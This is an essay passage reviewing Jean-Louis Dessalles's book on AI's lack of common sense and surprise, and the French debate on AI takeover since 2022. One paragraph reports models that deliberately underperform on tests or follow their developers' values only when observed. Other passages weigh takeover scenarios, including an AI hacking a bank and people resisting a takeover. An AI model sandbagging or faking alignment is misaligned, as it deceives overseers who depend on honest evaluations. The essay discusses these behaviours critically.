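In the 2021 article, Dessalles says that a neural network will not "see" that a face has no nose, and will either still recognise the person or take them for someone else. He attributes this to the network adding up differences over the whole picture. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels and we measure how far each one is from the typical face in standard deviations, the usual amount of variation at that pixel. A grainy photograph might be off by 0.5 everywhere. A face without a nose might be off by 2.5 at 400 pixels in the middle and by nothing elsewhere. The ordinary distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squares, is 50 in both cases. A system that relied on this distance could not tell the missing nose from the grain.

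Contrast can tell them apart. For an object o, Dessalles gives the formula

C(o) = Std(o − P(o))

where C now stands for contrast, P(o) is the closest typical example, and Std divides each difference by its usual variation. A cleaning step then discards the small values. If the cut-off is 2 standard deviations, nothing remains of the grain, while the missing nose leaves 400 pixels in the shape of a nose. This remainder is itself an image, so the same network can examine it and recognise what is missing. Dessalles hopes that such a system could also explain its judgements, for example that a building is odd because it has no door, or that an animal is too big to be a cat.

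The complexity drop then determines which differences are worth mentioning. Picking one face out of N takes log₂ N bits. "One eyebrow missing" is a very short description and may fit only one face in a large crowd. Two moles 9.2 mm and 17.7 mm to the left of the left eye may be just as rare, but describing them can take as many bits as picking out the face directly, so there is no drop and nobody mentions them.

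The image networks that Dessalles criticised could not report a missing nose, partly because they could only score labels. Today's chatbots accept pictures and answer in sentences, so "this man has no nose" is a possible answer. Existing kinds of network can also compute contrast. Engineers can train a network to redraw normal images, then subtract its version of an abnormal image from the original, which leaves the anomaly.

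It is harder to establish whether a model notices an anomaly on its own, because a question like "What is wrong with this face?" reveals that there is one. A fairer test would mix the picture with ordinary ones and ask only for captions. It should also include pictures with something added, such as a dog with five legs. A model that relied on what it had learned about dogs would report four legs, whereas one that used contrast would mention the fifth leg first.

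### Can models judge what is interesting?

Neural networks can at least acquire a preference for simplicity. In preregistered experiments, *How Occam's Razor Guides Human Inference* found that people with uncertain evidence lean towards the simpler explanation, as do networks trained on comparable tasks. But only people kept this preference in tasks where it made them do worse. Dessalles argues that a program whose output people must understand should share their bias, though a program searching DNA for functional patterns does not need it.

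Surprise is easier to measure than interest. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) uses perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly, to identify surprising scientific papers. The method fails if the model saw the papers in training, and it may miss a breakthrough in experimental technique described in ordinary prose. A page of random letters would also have a very high perplexity, but nobody would find it interesting. Dessalles uses Simplicity Theory to make the same point about white noise, which is hard to describe but equally hard to generate, so its U is zero. Perplexity can work for scientific papers because people have already filtered out the noise.

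A more direct attempt, *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026), gave AI agents Simplicity Theory as their criterion for drawing on a shared canvas. In 2016, much simpler programs that followed a single rule, to maximise unexpectedness around them, had produced what looked like an elementary form of creativity. The newer agents often confused having a short description with looking plain, so they simplified parts of the picture.

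Dessalles warns human readers against much the same mistake. A window is easy to describe as a kind of object, but a particular window is complex, because distinguishing it from all the others takes a lot of information. The agents' error is evidence that they misunderstood the theory, but weaker evidence that they cannot judge what is interesting, since people tell good stories without knowing the theory.

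## The fear of superintelligence and the book's reception

In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would do any human task within twenty years. Dessalles also uses the failure of this prediction to argue against the fear of superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. He thinks neural networks lack common sense, as earlier programs did, and that more data will not fix this. He therefore treats a machine takeover as fantasy and directs readers to more immediate harms. His conclusion follows only if a machine would need common sense to take control from people.

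In 2019 the record of AI forecasts supported Dessalles's position. In slides on the website of the Société informatique de France, Laurent Simon (2024) jokes that AI is good at predicting but its researchers are not, and sets the 1965 promise beside two other forecasts. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Elon Musk said in 2014 that the risk of something seriously dangerous happening was about five years off, which would have been 2019, the year Dessalles's book appeared.

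A missed date shows only that the forecaster got the date wrong. Herbert Simon was also betting on programs that follow hand-written rules, so his failed prediction is weak evidence about neural networks. He promised machines that could do human tasks, which is only the first of the two aims Dessalles separates in chapter six. Common sense matters to that promise only where a task requires it.

Dessalles doesn't say that superintelligence is impossible. Ghiskier and Moulai report that he finds it hard to establish what future AI will be able to do, and his final chapter criticizes only current conceptions of AI. In a 2021 article, he wrote that nobody can know what the successors of GPT-3 may do in five, ten or twenty years. The article opens with a text that GPT-3 produced for *The Guardian* in 2020, which included the words "Artificial intelligence will not destroy humans. Believe me."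 By Dessalles's own theory, this assurance is worthless because GPT-3 did not understand what it was saying.

His reassurance would also no longer hold if his own research succeeded. In the abstract of his Grenoble lecture of 2 May 2019, Dessalles suggests that the best way to improve AI may be to bridge the gap between it and human intelligence. One of his slides on the search for short descriptions as an approach to AI shows AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it in full. But its preference for short programs makes it better at obtaining reward, whatever the reward is, so a sense of simplicity would make a machine more capable without giving it better aims.

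The ten limitations of deep learning listed in the lecture all concern ability. The eighth, narrow expertise, is the most relevant to an AI takeover. Dessalles gives the examples of a Go program and a network that classifies skin cancer, neither of which could do the other's task. Language models have removed much of this limitation. Andler and Khamassi, who doubt that AI has reached general intelligence, accept that these models seem versatile and move fluidly between different kinds of questions.

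### The nearer harms

Chapter three is titled "Dangers réels et dangers fantasmés" ("Real dangers and imagined dangers"). Ghiskier and Moulai say it lists the problems AI poses for society in the short term, but they don't repeat the list. Work is the only social subject they clearly identify in the book. In the same year, Dessalles wrote a three-page article for *Le nouveau magazine littéraire* titled "Intelligence artificielle: Qui doit craindre pour son emploi ?" ("Who should fear for their job?").

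His theory suggests that loan officers, who judge many similar cases, should be more exposed than detectives. In 2021 he went further and supposed that networks could already replace dermatologists. Andler and Khamassi are more cautious about radiology. They think AI gives radiologists valuable tools, but that it was a mistake to predict the profession would disappear.

Another near-term question is who answers for what a robot does. Dessalles took it up in a 2021 chapter that asks whether a robot able to calculate its responsibility will be responsible for its acts. The slides in which Dessalles summarises Simplicity Theory give a formula:

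responsibility = Cw(s) − Cw(s‖a)

Cw(s) is the generation complexity of a situation s, and the second term is its generation complexity after action a. Suppose, for illustration, that a cyclist's fall on a quiet path normally has a generation complexity of 20 bits, but only 8 bits after a delivery robot has parked across the path. The robot's action then accounts for the 12-bit difference. It made the fall more likely whether or not the robot knew what a cyclist was, though this doesn't settle whether anyone should blame the robot.

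### A zombie could still do damage

Larger harms don't require understanding either. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and he would have lost even if the program had no idea what Go was. A program could likewise break into a bank's computers by reflex. If planning, persuasion and hacking are all intelligent tasks, a system could be dangerous by doing them well, even if Dessalles is right that it is a zombie.

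Anselin, in *Robots parleurs*, makes a similar point in a May 2026 review of Thibaut Giraud's book *La Parole aux machines*. Giraud describes models that deliberately do badly in tests, or that follow their developers' values only when observed. Anselin objects that calling this autonomy may be too anthropomorphic. He suggests that the models may just be complex statistical systems, with no secret goals, whose results become unpredictable when conditions change. But he concedes that the practical effects, including the danger, may be similar.

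Dessalles has a good reply. Go has fixed rules, and AlphaGo had practised on millions of positions. People resisting a takeover would change their behaviour, cut the power and set traps that appear in no training data. A machine with only ready-made reactions would soon fail. To succeed, it would need what Dessalles calls reflection. On this view, machines would need common sense for the task people fear most, so their lack of it really would be reassuring.

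Andler and Khamassi offer a second argument against fears of a takeover. These fears assume that a machine will set its own goals, but when an "autonomous" submarine recovers an object from a wreck, its operator chose that goal. They find it hard to see how a machine could acquire autonomy of its own.

Their other examples show why neither defence is enough. A robot told to move an object as fast as possible might throw it and break it. A human set the goal, but the damage happened because the robot lacked the common sense to know, without being told, not to break things. Military robots with very limited cognitive abilities have already injured and killed people by mistake. These accidents are far from a takeover, but they undermine the idea that a machine without common sense is harmless. The first defence also weakens as machines get better at reflection, and today's models already do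 sums and make diagnoses that nobody prepared for them.

### Forecasts and warnings since 2022

Doubters have made wrong forecasts too, as Dessalles did when he wrote that networks could not learn to calculate. Andler and Khamassi recall that most researchers at first saw artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any task that humans can, as a utopia, a marketing exercise or at best a call to be bold. The advances of the 2010s made the idea respectable again, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 greatly weakened the remaining scepticism.

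Anyone who concluded from Simon's failed forecast that every bold forecast should be discounted would have been badly prepared for ChatGPT. But a change in expert opinion weakens the argument from failed promises more than it supports the fear of superintelligence, because it doesn't show that a machine could or would seize power.

Companies that build the strongest systems have also made plans for much more powerful AI. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, but it dissolved the team the following year. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy of adopting stricter safeguards as its models gained more dangerous abilities. Such a policy depends on what a model can do, the first of Dessalles's two aims, and not on whether it understands.

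Companies' plans and warnings do not prove danger. Andler and Khamassi agree with Jean-Gabriel Ganascia that AI executives have a commercial and political interest in alarm, because it makes them look indispensable to governments considering regulating them. This interest is a good reason to check the executives' claims, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Andler and Khamassi also name two prominent researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who take the danger seriously.

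### The book's critics

The book seems to have few published reviews. The most substantial is by Ghiskier and Moulai, of the University of Limoges, in the journal *Interfaces numériques*. They credit Dessalles with a critical approach that brings out the real issues in AI's future, and they admire the planet passage as a skilful summary of the zombie chapter. They also make three complaints.

One criticism is that Dessalles does not discuss the difference between correlation and causation, which matters whenever an AI system helps to make decisions. The criticism is fair, since the book has a chapter on social dangers. A bank's network might learn that owners of a certain phone repay their loans more often. A customer could then buy the phone and get a loan without becoming any more reliable. Discussing this problem would even have helped Dessalles's case, since a system that only matches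 patterns would be likely to mistake a correlation for a cause.

The reviewers go too far when they say that AI cannot tell a cause from a coincidence. Dessalles's publications include a 2021 paper on finding causal relations in smart homes and a 2023 paper on improving causal learning through interventions. A program that can switch off a heater and check whether the room cools has a way to tell the two apart. Dessalles evidently knew the problem, which makes its absence from the book more surprising.

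Andler and Khamassi's complaint about "cognitivism", the study of intelligence as a set of mental operations, is fair for chapter three but much less so for the rest. A book about whether machines understand has to discuss mental operations. But those operations explain very little about who controls AI or who is harmed by its mistakes. Andler and Khamassi recall two events that a better theory of intelligence would not have prevented: Google gained access to the medical data of 1.6 million British patients after it bought DeepMind, and Meta ignored internal warnings about Instagram's effect on teenage girls' body image.

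The third complaint, about work, is the hardest to judge because Ghiskier and Moulai do not explain what Dessalles gets wrong. One clue is their reading list, which includes Antonio Casilli's *En attendant les robots* (2019), on the workers hidden behind supposedly artificial intelligence, and a book by Bernard Friot that distinguishes work from employment. Leaving out these hidden workers is a real gap in an account of matching, because somebody has to label the examples that a network learns to match. An article about who might lose a job to AI doesn't fill that gap if it leaves out the jobs that AI creates and conceals.

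Some later French writers have not engaged with the book. Andler and Khamassi's chapter, forthcoming from Dessalles's publisher, Odile Jacob, cites Ganascia on the singularity but not Dessalles. Anselin names Luc Julia and the philosopher Raphaël Enthoven as Giraud's particular targets.

### Dessalles after ChatGPT

Dessalles kept to his position as language models improved. Télécom Paris lists a July 2022 interview under his statement that current AI techniques have intrinsic limits. The next interview on its list appeared in *Les Échos* in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, under the title "L'IA n'est pas encore... intelligente" ("AI is not yet... intelligent"). Both "current" and "not yet" leave room for a different kind of AI. According to the school's summary of the *Les Échos* interview, Dessalles sees the capacity to be surprised as a fundamental difference between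 humans and AI.

In a set of slides from 2021 or later, Dessalles repeats that intelligent behaviour must be computed "in part on the fly". His examples are a little bacterium, a little book and a little galaxy. No single size counts as little, so a listener has to compare each thing with others of its kind, an operation he calls contrast. His 2024 study with Giovanni Sileno, on passwords and round numbers, continued the work on simplicity.

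The emphasis on surprise could look like a retreat, now that AI can handle sums and questions about dead animals. Giraud calls this kind of retreat the "sophisme de la motte et de la basse-cour" (the motte-and-bailey fallacy). As Anselin explains it, some defenders of human uniqueness first say that a machine will never do a particular task, and when one does, they fall back on a vague difference that nobody can put into words.

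This charge applies only partly to Dessalles. Several of his specific predictions failed, but surprise was central to his theory long before ChatGPT, and he defines it with a formula. Researchers can still test whether a model picks out the events that people would find surprising. The claim that surprise is a *fundamental* difference is harder to defend. Giraud points out that people can phrase a request to a model in practically endless ways, and one may bring out an ability that the others don't. This makes it very difficult to show that a model can't do something, and a handful of failures would not be enough.

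### The French debate since 2023

The French discussion soon turned to systems much broader than the image networks of 2019. Delahaye (2024), writing in *Pour la Science* that January, listed what chatbots could do, including explaining jokes, and asked whether people had finally given machines a broad intelligence.

In *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*, the philosopher Daniel Andler (2023) treats human and artificial intelligence as closely linked puzzles, which he claims to solve. He argues that human intelligence consists largely of handling situations, many of which are not problems with a solution, and concludes that it cannot be measured on the same scale as AI. Like Dessalles, he therefore rejects the single scale on which Laurent Alexandre described machines overtaking people. Florian Forestier, who interviewed Andler for the *Revue politique et parlementaire*, adds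 that alarm about human-like AI often distracts from more concrete dangers to jobs and privacy, and from the habit of replacing politics with technology.

At the World Policy Conference on 4 November 2023, Andler (2023) distinguished two projects that had been part of AI from the start: building a computer system that thinks as humans do, and automating the solution of as many kinds of problem as possible. Dessalles draws a similar distinction. In the English text of the talk, Andler called worry about existential risk "misplaced" and said that AI's main purpose was to give people powerful, trustworthy helpers.

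Two years later, Andler and Khamassi take the future more seriously. They describe a possible "surpuissante" (overpowerful) AI, which would go far beyond today's systems without resembling human intelligence. People would recognise it by correct answers that they could not have found themselves and whose origin they could not explain. Andler and Khamassi think such systems may arrive within years or decades and that society should prepare. They still think fears that AI will subjugate or wipe out humanity are exaggerated, and they worry more about the few people who control it. Their position is stronger than Dessalles's because it does not depend on AI remaining weak.

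Their case that AI still lacks common sense has aged less well. In one of their examples, ChatGPT was told that five shirts take five hours to dry in the sun and answered that thirty would take thirty hours. Current chatbots answer this correctly. La Vie des idées (2026) describes the same problem in its review of *Déshumanités numériques*, the sociologist Dominique Boullier's book about society's failure to keep up with technology. According to the review, language models had made further major advances in the ten months since the book came out.

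Anselin shows how far the argument has moved from Julia's claim that AI does not exist. He accepts Giraud's evidence that language models build internal representations, such as a chessboard reconstructed from written lists of moves. When researchers altered the neurons that represented a piece, the model played on as if the piece were gone. Anselin still doubts that producing coherent text is enough for speech, if speech requires intention, lived experience and a place in social life. But he asks those who insist on a difference between people and machines to state it precisely.

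The older scepticism persists. In *L'IA est-elle vraiment intelligente* (2026), an interview from the Bordeaux computing laboratory LaBRI, the researcher L. Simon says that humans embody their intelligence, can examine their own reasoning and are willing to stand by their choices. AI can state falsehoods very confidently and suffer no consequences. This lack of accountability has little to do with a machine's abilities, and it gives people a reason to worry about highly capable machines.
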